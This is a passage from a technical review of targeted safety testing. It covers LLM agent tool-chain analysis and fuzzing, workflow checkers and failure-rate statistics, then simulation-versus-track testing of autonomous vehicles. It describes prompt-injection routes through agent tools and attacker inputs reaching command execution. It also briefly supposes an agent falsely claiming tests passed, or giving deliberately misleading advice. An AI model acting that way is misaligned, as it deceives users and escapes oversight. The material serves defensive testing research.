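| Nothing | the output shows no trace of a system prompt |

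The labels also account for whether the output is prose, structured data, or something a computer can execute, because a shell command that is harmless in prose may run in a tool call. The final list has 25 labels, 15 from theory and ten that the researchers added after reading 200 examples.

Four of the labels mean that the value had no effect on the output, because the language model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the necessary ability, or refused. An input counts as blocked only if all its labels are among these four. Three language models labelled 8,119 inputs from open-source Python programs, and Xu and colleagues kept each label that at least two of the models chose. Only 7% of the inputs were blocked.

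To test the method, they took 353 pairs of an input and a dangerous operation, from 62 program files. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the input could influence what reached the operation, and the majority answered yes for 110 pairs. The F1 score in the results combines precision, the share of reported flows that are real, with recall, the share of real flows that the method reports:

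| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every pair | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| A language model judges the whole path at once (best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Labels first, then a language model traces the program code (best of four) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

The percentages in the last row correspond to 7 missed flows and 39 false alarms, although the paper's error analysis counts 17 of each.

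Most of the improvement in F1 score from 47.5% to 81.7% comes from the step after labeling, in which a language model traces the output through the program code to the dangerous operation. The published label counts imply that at most 38 of the 243 harmless pairs had a blocking label, and discarding all 38 would raise the first method's F1 score to only about 52%.

Xu and colleagues did not include a fairer baseline, which would run the same code analysis on the assumption that every input passes through the language model. Their figures imply that it would have scored at least 71%, so the labels add at most about 11 percentage points.

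### Soundness that depends on the labels

A sound analysis of this kind reports every real flow, possibly along with some false ones. Xu and colleagues claim soundness only relative to their labels. The analysis keeps every real flow through the language model as long as no input that influences the output receives only blocking labels. They cannot prove that this condition holds, because nobody can derive the labels from the model's internals. They can only measure how well the labellers agree and how often the results are wrong.

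Of the 353 pairs, 30 had the label "ignored", but the reviewers judged that an attacker could exploit four of these, which suggests that some labels were wrong. Some of the four may also have had other labels, in which case the method would still have kept them.

The labelling method is a larger concern for security testing. A program filled each slot in a prompt with a plausible value, and the labellers compared that value with the output. An attacker would choose a value that is much harder for the language model to ignore. A refusal is also weak evidence that a flow is blocked, because the model may accept the same request in different words.

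The method's score on a second test partly depends on such labels. Xu and colleagues applied it to six security flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, before and after the developers fixed them, and it classified all 12 versions correctly. In five of the fixed versions the language model ignored the attack, and in the sixth it refused. The labels therefore show that these attacks stopped working, whereas a permission that removes the transition would stop every attack along that route.

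An agent also calls its language model many times, and each output becomes part of a later prompt. Xu and colleagues labelled single calls and left chains of calls to future work. An error in one label could hide every flow that depends on that call.

### Extracting chains from real agents

The 20 open-source agent applications that Wu and colleagues analysed have 998 tools, or about 50 each. With 50 tools there are more than six million possible sequences of four calls, and most make no sense. ChainFuzzer therefore starts from the dangerous operations and works backwards:

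1. It searches the tools' code for operations such as running a command or querying a database. It keeps a tool only if the tool's inputs can influence what the operation does, which was true of 199 tools.
2. It links two tools if the output of one fits an input of the other, for example when both handle a web address. It also links them if one saves data that the other can read later, for example through a file.
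3. It follows these links backwards from each of the 199 tools to find the chains that could supply their inputs.
4. A language model discards chains that no realistic task would produce, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index.

This left 2,388 candidate chains. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand, ten from each application, and found that every link was real in 183, or 91.5%. They did not measure how many real chains the method had missed.

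Step 2 deliberately includes too many links, but step 4 may remove real chains. A chain that looks implausible to a language model may also be one that developers have not thought to test. For finding rare failures, it might be better to test such chains last than to discard them. *AgentRaft* (2026), which looks for agents that expose more data than they should, also matches tool inputs and outputs before using a language model to check the links.

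### Getting an agent to follow the chain

Testing a candidate chain requires a prompt that makes the agent call its tools in order. ChainFuzzer has a language model write a step-by-step request for a plausible task. ChainFuzzer then runs the agent on this request and records each tool call, with its arguments, result and any error. If the agent deviates from the chain, a language model compares the record with the planned chain, identifies the cause, and revises the part of the prompt responsible.

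In the four-tool example, the agent might pass the text of the patch to the `run` tool, which expects a file name. The repaired prompt would tell the agent to save the patch under a particular name and then run that file. Other common causes of failure are a missing file or login, a request for the user's approval, and a detour through another tool. The process repeats until the agent completes the chain five times in a row or the budget runs out.

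Wu and colleagues tested this repair on the sample of 200 chains, with ten runs per chain. They report that it raised reachability, the share of runs in which the agent completed the planned chain, from 27.05% (541 of 2,000 runs) to 95.45% (1,909 runs). The share of chains that an agent completed five times in a row rose from 9.5% to 92.5%. Across all 2,388 candidate chains, ChainFuzzer found a prompt that met this five-in-a-row standard for 2,213, or 92.7%.

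The agents ran on GPT-5.1, which newer models have replaced. A newer model would probably follow more of the original prompts, so the repair might add less.

Concretisation is much easier for a language-model agent than for an image classifier, because a tester can tell the agent in words which tools to use. The tester can also see from the recorded calls where a failed attempt went wrong.

However, the resulting prompt may be unlike anything an ordinary user would write. A successful test shows that the agent will carry out the chain when a user spells out the steps. That is directly relevant if the user is the attacker, one of the cases Wu and colleagues consider. If the danger comes from a web page, the tester also needs to know whether an ordinary request, such as "find a patch for this bug", leads to the same calls. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often ordinary requests trigger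 the 2,388 chains, so their study does not show whether random use would have missed them.

### Searching a small model of a calendar agent

ChainFuzzer produces runnable prompts, but many formal analyses of agents don't go beyond an abstract model. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) study a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the other participants, revealing what the appointment is for even though no attacker is involved.

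Doshi and colleagues described the tools and messages in Alloy, a modelling language with a program that checks every case up to a chosen size. They labelled each piece of data by whether it is private and whether it is trustworthy. With no other rules, the program quickly found a trace in which private data reaches an outside email. After they added rules such as requiring the user's confirmation, the program found no violation. Harmless traces, such as moving an event and telling the participants, were still possible.

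Doshi and colleagues present this as confirmation that violations cannot occur with the given tools. But the search covers only traces up to a fixed length, so a longer trace could still contain a violation, as in bounded model checking. The result also depends on correct labels. Doshi and colleagues propose that tool providers supply the labels and that software outside the agent check every call against the rules.

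The study produced no tests and did not run a real agent. However, a tester could easily turn the leaking trace into a test by putting a private appointment and a clashing meeting in a calendar, asking the agent to resolve the conflict, and reading the email it sends.

### Checking the workflow that a developer wrote

Many developers limit the language model's choices by fixing a workflow, a graph of steps in which the model decides only at certain branches. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents APSIS, a program that extracts this graph from the developer's code and looks for 12 kinds of fault. Where the model chooses a branch during a run, APSIS treats every branch it can identify as possible. It treats a connection as unsafe if it cannot work out where the connection leads.

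In one example, an "analyse" step always leads to a "verify" step, which always leads back to "analyse". A loop of this kind once cost $47,000. APSIS detects the loop because no path leads from it to an end point. In some frameworks, however, APSIS does not flag a loop that has an exit, even if the language model never chooses it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) addresses similar loops, in which an agent can repeat costly actions without an effective limit.

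The shape of the graph is often not enough to reveal a fault. In an example workflow from NVIDIA, several steps summarised parts of a document collection in parallel and wrote their results to one shared list. The workflow had no rule for combining simultaneous results, so one summary could overwrite another, or the program could crash. The fault appeared only with batches large enough for steps to write at the same time, so tests with small batches would have missed it. APSIS found it because its graph also records how the workflow combines shared data.

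Chen, Li and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions. APSIS found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It found 50% of the faults when it used only the shape of the graph. Three language models that judged the same workflows found 77% to 88% of the faults, but also flagged 49% to 67% of the corrected versions.

In projects outside this collection, APSIS found 36 previously unknown faults, and the developers have fixed 33 of them. It identifies the faulty step, which is often enough for a developer to repair it, but it doesn't run the workflow or produce tests. It missed 16% of the known faults, so a workflow that passes may still be faulty.

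### Asking a language model to list the dangers

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeAudit, which produces tests but no proof. A language model reads the tool descriptions, lists sequences of calls that a user might trigger, and identifies how each sequence could go wrong. It then writes a concrete request and situation for each sequence. SafeAudit then runs the agent on these tests, and another language model checks whether the agent's tool calls were unsafe.

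The main experiments measure what existing collections of safety tests miss. The researchers turned each collection into short rules, added the rules to the agent's instructions, and counted the new tests that still led to unsafe behaviour. They generated 500 tests for each of 12 environments and ran them on agents built on three different language models. For comparison, they asked a language model to write unsafe cases directly, without listing tool sequences first.

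SafeAudit's tests exposed more remaining failures than the directly written tests in all 36 combinations of environment and language model. For an email agent with GPT-4o-mini, for example, 56.4% of SafeAudit's tests still led to unsafe behaviour, compared with 31.8% of the directly written tests. A more elaborate existing method did better than SafeAudit in five of the 36 combinations. These results suggest that organising tests by tool sequence helps find failures, but SafeAudit also varied the users' roles and how much freedom they gave the agent, so the tool sequences may not explain the whole difference.

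The share of tests that exposed remaining failures rose as the researchers added more tests, then levelled off. It may have levelled off because the language model stopped producing new kinds of test, so this does not show that SafeAudit found every kind of failure. Chen, Yan and colleagues explicitly do not claim completeness.

The three methods differ in what they search and in what a clean result means:

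| Study | What the method searches | What a clean result means | Does it produce tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues (Alloy) | every trace of a small abstraction, up to a fixed length | the abstraction has no violation within that length | no, but a violating trace could become one |
| Chen, Li and colleagues (APSIS) | the workflow graph in the developer's code | none of the 12 fault patterns matched | no, it names the faulty step |
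| Chen, Yan and colleagues (SafeAudit) | sequences and situations that a language model suggests | none of the suggested tests caused unsafe behaviour | yes |

Some newer work combines test generation with formal checks or workflow graphs. *MANTRA* (2026) has a language model write a formal description of a domain and the checks for each test, then uses a solver to see whether they agree. This produced 285 tasks in six domains, with up to 148 tools per domain. The solver cannot detect a mistake that appears in both the description and the checks, although a manual review of the validated tests found none. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) builds its workflow graph without the agent's code. Its evaluation describes each test as a rule the agent should enforce and a user action that might make the agent break it.

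Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is sound, complete and scalable and also preserves the meaning of the requirements and the agent's usefulness. They identify the written requirement as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only about 25% to 34% of descriptions into a formal planning language. Even an exhaustive search can look for the wrong failure if it is based on a wrong translation.

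### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

The tool graph shows which actions are possible, but not how likely the language model is to take them. In SafeAudit's results, that likelihood varied widely between agents in the same environment. In the email environment, 9.8% of its tests still led to unsafe behaviour with GPT-5, compared with 45% with Qwen3-32B. In the banking environment, the figures were 6.6% and 37.2%. The judge was correct about 91.5% of the time in an earlier evaluation, so its errors could account for part of the lowest rates, but they are unlikely to explain the large differences between agents.

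Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect in OpenClaw. They tried to reproduce every closed report of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. Only six of the attacks still worked on the two language models they used, and Xu and colleagues credit safety training for stopping the rest. The tool graph would presumably still have contained a route for the failed attacks, but the newer models did not follow it.

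If the tools and permissions make an action impossible, it stays impossible when the developer switches to another language model. But when an action is possible and the current model doesn't take it, the developer has to run the tests again after every update.

A tool graph can also be too coarse to distinguish a correct action from a harmful one. In one of SafeAudit's tests, the agent replied to the right email about an invoice but copied the payment link from a different, possibly malicious, email. Copying the right link would have required the same sequence of tools. To represent this failure, the abstraction has to record which email each piece of data came from. Similarly, a bank transfer to an outdated account number looks like a correct transfer unless the abstraction records whether anyone has confirmed the number.

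Adding such facts works if the failure involves data that software can track. The calendar agent's leak appears in the text of an email, but Doshi and colleagues could still represent it by labelling the appointment as private and tracking that label to the email tool. This over-approximates the leak because it also flags emails that use private data without revealing it.

Deception may not show up in an agent's tool calls. If an agent tells its user that a program passed its tests when it never ran them, the record of tool calls shows that no tests ran, but somebody still has to read the reply to notice the false claim. If an agent gives deliberately misleading advice without using any tools, its tool record is empty, just as it would be if the advice were honest. No state in the tool graph distinguishes these two cases, so a search for reachable states cannot generate a test for that failure.

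## What a targeted failure says about failure rates and real systems

A failed targeted test shows that the failure can happen, at least in the simulator, but not how often it would happen in use. To estimate a failure rate, the tester also has to know how common the tested situation is and what happens in other situations.

### Adding up the rates inside and outside a region

Suppose an analysis flags a region of situations in which errors by the learned component can cause a failure. Every run in real use falls either inside or outside that region, so

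rate = m·f + (1 − m)·g

where m is the share of real use that falls in the region, f is the failure rate inside it, and g is the rate outside.

If m = 0.001 and f = 0.05, the region contributes 0.00005 to the overall failure rate, or one failure in 20,000 runs. A tester who samples only inside the region sees a failure about every 20 runs, which also makes f easy to measure. A thousand such runs would produce about 50 failures and put f between 3.7% and 6.5% with 95% confidence. Collecting 50 failures from the region by ordinary sampling would take about a million runs.

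The tester can estimate m without running the system under test, by counting how often the situation occurs in recordings of ordinary use. Any error in m directly affects the result. For the agent tool chains that Wu and colleagues tested, m is still unknown.

The value of g depends on how the abstraction treated the learned component. If the abstraction let the component behave arbitrarily and over-approximated everything else, and no failure is reachable outside the region, then g is zero and the overall rate is 0.00005. If the abstraction left the component out, the component may also cause failures outside the region. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 runs outside the region without a failure only show that g is below 0.0003, which is six times the 0.00005 that the tester measured. Lowering the bound to 0.00005 would take about 60,000 such runs.

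*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) concludes from statistical models that neither scenario-based testing nor driving many miles is always better. One reason suggested by the formula is that targeted tests are efficient when most failures lie in the flagged region, but provide no information about g.

Even inside the region, a few hard tests are not enough to estimate f, because a car that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked eight open-source autopilots against the common assumption that passing a hard test means passing easier ones, and against a related assumption. Most of the autopilots did not satisfy them. The tester therefore has to sample the whole region, including its easier parts.

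### Weighting tests from a different distribution

The samples inside a region should also have the same mix of situations as real use. If they don't, *importance weighting* can correct for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the tests. The tester gives each test the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) and calculates

estimated rate = (1/n) · (sum of the weights of all failed tests)

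For example, suppose 10% of real drives are in the dark, but a tester runs 500 tests in the dark and 500 in daylight. A dark test has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and a daylight test has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If 50 dark tests and one daylight test fail, the raw failure rate is 5.1%. The weighted estimate is (50 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/1,000, or about 1.2%.

The correction works only if the tests can produce every situation in which the system fails in real use. If the tester never drives in fog, reweighting the other runs can't account for failures in fog. Large weights also make the estimate unstable. In the example, one more daylight failure would raise the estimate as much as nine more failures in the dark.

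The tester cannot calculate a weight for a witness trace, because the solver returns whichever solution it finds first, with no known probability q(x). The tester can instead use the trace to define a region around the failure, then draw random tests from that region with known probabilities.

### Estimating rates for long drives from short ones

*Statistical model checking* estimates the probability that a system meets a formal requirement by running it many times and checking each run. It needs no model of the learned component, but it normally needs new runs for every scenario. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) reuse runs by testing a simulated car separately on a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve, then combining the results to estimate what would happen on a longer route.

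To combine a straight road with an intersection, the program has to track how close the car already is to violating the requirement. If the requirement forbids more than one near-stop, for example, the program records whether the car has had one on the straight road. The program also has to account for the car's speed and position when it reaches the intersection, because the separate intersection tests may have started differently. It therefore gives each intersection test an importance weight equal to how often a car leaving the straight road would be in that starting state, divided by how often the tests started there.

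Pomalapally and colleagues compared these estimates with direct tests for all 28 combinations of seven routes and four requirements. They used 1,000 runs of each whole route and 1,000 runs of each piece. According to their published figures, the two estimates of the probability of meeting the requirement differed by 0.039 on average and by 0.116 at most. They attribute the largest difference to the car arriving at a piece in different states from those in which the separate tests of that piece began.

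In 15 minutes, the new method produced 14.6 times as many runs as direct testing on average, because the pieces are short and can run in parallel. Its estimates differed from their reference values by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for direct testing. But each method's reference was its own result from the 1,000-run experiment, so these figures measure how quickly the estimates settle, not how accurate they are. With the same total computing time, the two methods did about equally well, at 0.038 and 0.039. The new method still has the advantage that one set of short runs serves all seven routes.

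The method is not yet precise enough for rare failures. An error of 0.03 matters little when the probability is 0.7, but it is 600 times the failure rate of 0.00005 in the earlier example.

### Which tools need the fewest simulations

Reachability analysis is one way to choose the next simulation. Another is to use an optimiser that tries to bring the robustness value below zero. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that more recent methods learn to predict that value and typically use Bayesian optimisation, which tries both promising and unexplored inputs. Adaptive sampling splits the input space into parts and uses the results so far to decide where to sample next. These methods can be combined with reachability analysis. In *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing*, Bogomolov,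 Frehse and colleagues (2019) used reachable sets to narrow an optimiser's search, which made it faster and let it find failures in more of the test problems.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition, compares falsification tools on common problems, with uniform random testing as a baseline. Each tool gets ten attempts at each requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. An organiser then checks the submitted inputs if the validation software supports the model.

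*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents results for eight tools. Two of the models, a car's automatic gearbox and a line of five cars, have 16 requirements in total. With a fixed format for the input signals, either GLLMPro or CRLFal needed the fewest simulations on average for 13 of the 16. GLLMPro prompts a language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs and gives it the robustness values of earlier attempts. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to choose the inputs step by step. Neither tool computes reachable sets. Khandait and colleagues name no overall winner, because the tools work very differently and some attempted only some of the problems.

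FalCAuN, one of the 2026 tools, learns a small finite model from simulations and searches it exhaustively with a model checker. With a freer input format, it found a speed-limit violation that random testing never found, but it needed 128 simulations to find an engine-limit violation that random testing found after about eight.

The best evidence for reachability analysis comes from the previous year. FReaK, which Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues presented in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (2024), searches the reachable set of a learned linear model. Khandait (2025) reports in *ARCH-COMP 2025* that FReaK needed the fewest simulations for 15 of the same 16 requirements with the freer input format. It was also the only tool to find a failure in a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, taking 45 simulations on average. No tool found one in 2026,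 when FReaK did not take part.

The benchmark problems did not change between the two years, so a rough comparison is possible. These are the average numbers of simulations in successful attempts, with the fixed input format:

| Requirement | Uniform random | CRLFal (2026) | GLLMPro (2026) | FReaK (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | no failure found | 30.7 | 1 | 4.5 |
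| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 18.8 | 20.7 | 1 | 2.2 |
| If the engine stays below 3,000, car speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 472.2 | 53.3 | 316.7 (9 of 10 attempts) | 17.4 |
| The gap between the last two cars keeps returning to at least 8 | no failure found | 43.6 (8 of 10 attempts) | no result | 1,349.9 |

GLLMPro broke the first limit with its first input every time. Its prompts keep the original signal names, so the language model could predict that full throttle without braking would make the car go too fast. Random inputs seldom hold the throttle that high for long enough. An input that breaks the third requirement is harder to predict because the car has to speed up while the engine stays slow, and FReaK did much better than GLLMPro on that requirement.

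These problems provide little evidence about very rare failures, though. Random testing found violations of 13 of the 16 requirements in all ten attempts, so most of the failures are common enough to find by sampling.

The competition also includes an adaptive sampler, Part-X, which estimates the share of inputs that fail. For the speed limit of 120, it found a failure after about 30 simulations and put the failing share below 0.06%. For another gearbox requirement, it gave zero as both the lower and upper bounds, although it had found a failure in all ten attempts. Random testing needed 74 simulations on average to find one, so the true share is probably above 1%. Even a correct share would equal the failure rate in use only if every input were equally likely.

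### What a fair comparison needs

Simulation counts leave out solver time and developers' work. FReaK uses a solver to choose each new input, and *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies this step as the bottleneck. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. Another ARCH-COMP tool, ATheNA, uses hints that its developers wrote for each requirement after reverse-engineering the model, and the competition doesn't count that work.

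A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of simulations and report total computing time, including solving and training, along with the time an engineer spends building the abstraction. Suppose the abstraction takes two weeks to build and a simulation takes three minutes. One computer could run 6,720 simulations in those two weeks. If the failure occurs in one run in 1,000, random testing would have a 99.9% chance of finding it in that time. If it occurs in one run in 100,000, the chance is only 6.5%, and the abstraction is much more likely to be worth the effort. An engineer can also reuse the abstraction for later versions of the software, which spreads the work of building it over several test campaigns.

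A baseline for reachability-guided testing should search the same inputs too, using the robustness value as feedback. A comparison with random testing alone would not show whether any improvement came from the reachability analysis or from the feedback. The VIVAS highway study had no baseline, and the TaxiNet study compared its computing time with that of exhaustive simulation.

Testers should also count failures the same way for both methods. Li and colleagues warn that many generators create situations that the vehicle could not handle even with perfect software. A generator that produces mostly unavoidable crashes would score well if every collision counted. Testers should also run each method several times and report the unsuccessful runs, because averaging only the successful ones makes an unreliable tool look fast.

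### Simulated failures on a test track

All the rates so far describe the simulated system. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simulated failures recur with a real car. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, and turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. In a detailed digital copy of the test track, the researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

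They sampled 1,294 simulated tests at random from a formal description of the scenario, without a reachability analysis, and 2% were unsafe. They then repeated seven of the tests on the track with a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

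The simulated failures therefore recurred in five of the eight track runs (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is 24% to 91%. Both unsafe tests failed at least twice on the track, so a tester who ran each only once could easily have dismissed a real failure as spurious.

The track failures also had different causes. In the run with the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run of the same test, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between yielding and going first. Fremont and colleagues diagnosed only the track runs, so an unsafe run on the track may have had a different cause from the simulated failure.

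The track results can be used to correct a failure rate from simulation. Let r be the share of simulated failures that recur and s the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. The real failure rate inside a region is then

f(real) = r·f(simulated) + s·(1 − f(simulated))

With r = 5/8, s = 1/15 and a simulated failure rate of 0.05, the first term is 0.031 and the second is 0.063. The real failure rate would be about 0.095, and two thirds of it would come from situations that passed in simulation. These figures are only illustrative, because s depends on a single unsafe run and most of the safe tests were deliberately close to failures. But they show why a track campaign should also include tests that passed in simulation.

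Some of the differences arose because the platform that moved the dummy could not start automatically, so somebody had to trigger it when a timer ran out. To reduce such errors, Fremont and colleagues measured what had happened in four track runs and simulated each one again five times. The largest deviation between the real and simulated paths was still about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

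Estimating low failure rates with track tests would also take too much labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. Even if all 25 runs had been safe, the failure rate in that scenario could still have been as high as 12%.

### Later evidence on the gap between simulation and reality

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a closed road. The researchers recreated two generated scenarios and ran each 15 times, limiting the vehicle's speed for safety. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle in 73.3% of runs and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 60%. These results confirm that the scenarios are hard for a real vehicle. They don't show how well simulation separates safe scenarios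 from unsafe ones, because the experiment included no scenarios that the vehicle had passed in simulation.

A simulator can produce failures that don't occur in reality, and it can miss failures that do. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, calls the first kind of error a false alarm and says the second leads to false confidence. Rerunning a failed test in another simulator can filter out some false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) does this for a lane-keeping system by comparing how often each test fails in different simulators. But rerunning only the failed tests cannot reduce false confidence, because it leaves out the tests that passed.

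The size of the gap between simulation and reality depends on which part of the system causes the failure. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that engineers at several companies said a simulator may be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception. Lighting, shadows and reflections are particularly hard to reproduce. This affects targeted testing because many of its witness traces depend on an error by an image classifier. A classifier may misclassify a simulated image but classify the real scene correctly, or the reverse.

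Testers can reduce this problem by using real sensors. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation, fully real driving, and two methods that connect physical components to a simulation. One of those two methods, mixed reality, reproduced real failures better than the other method or pure simulation.

Errors in the simulated physics can be just as large. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to drive forwards. The real car turned at up to 40 degrees per second, and the simulated one at up to 208. The simulated acceleration peaked at about 4.9 times gravity, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. If an engineer used this simulator to set the limits of an abstraction, the abstraction's reachable states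 would include spins that no real car could perform, and a solver could return them as witness traces.
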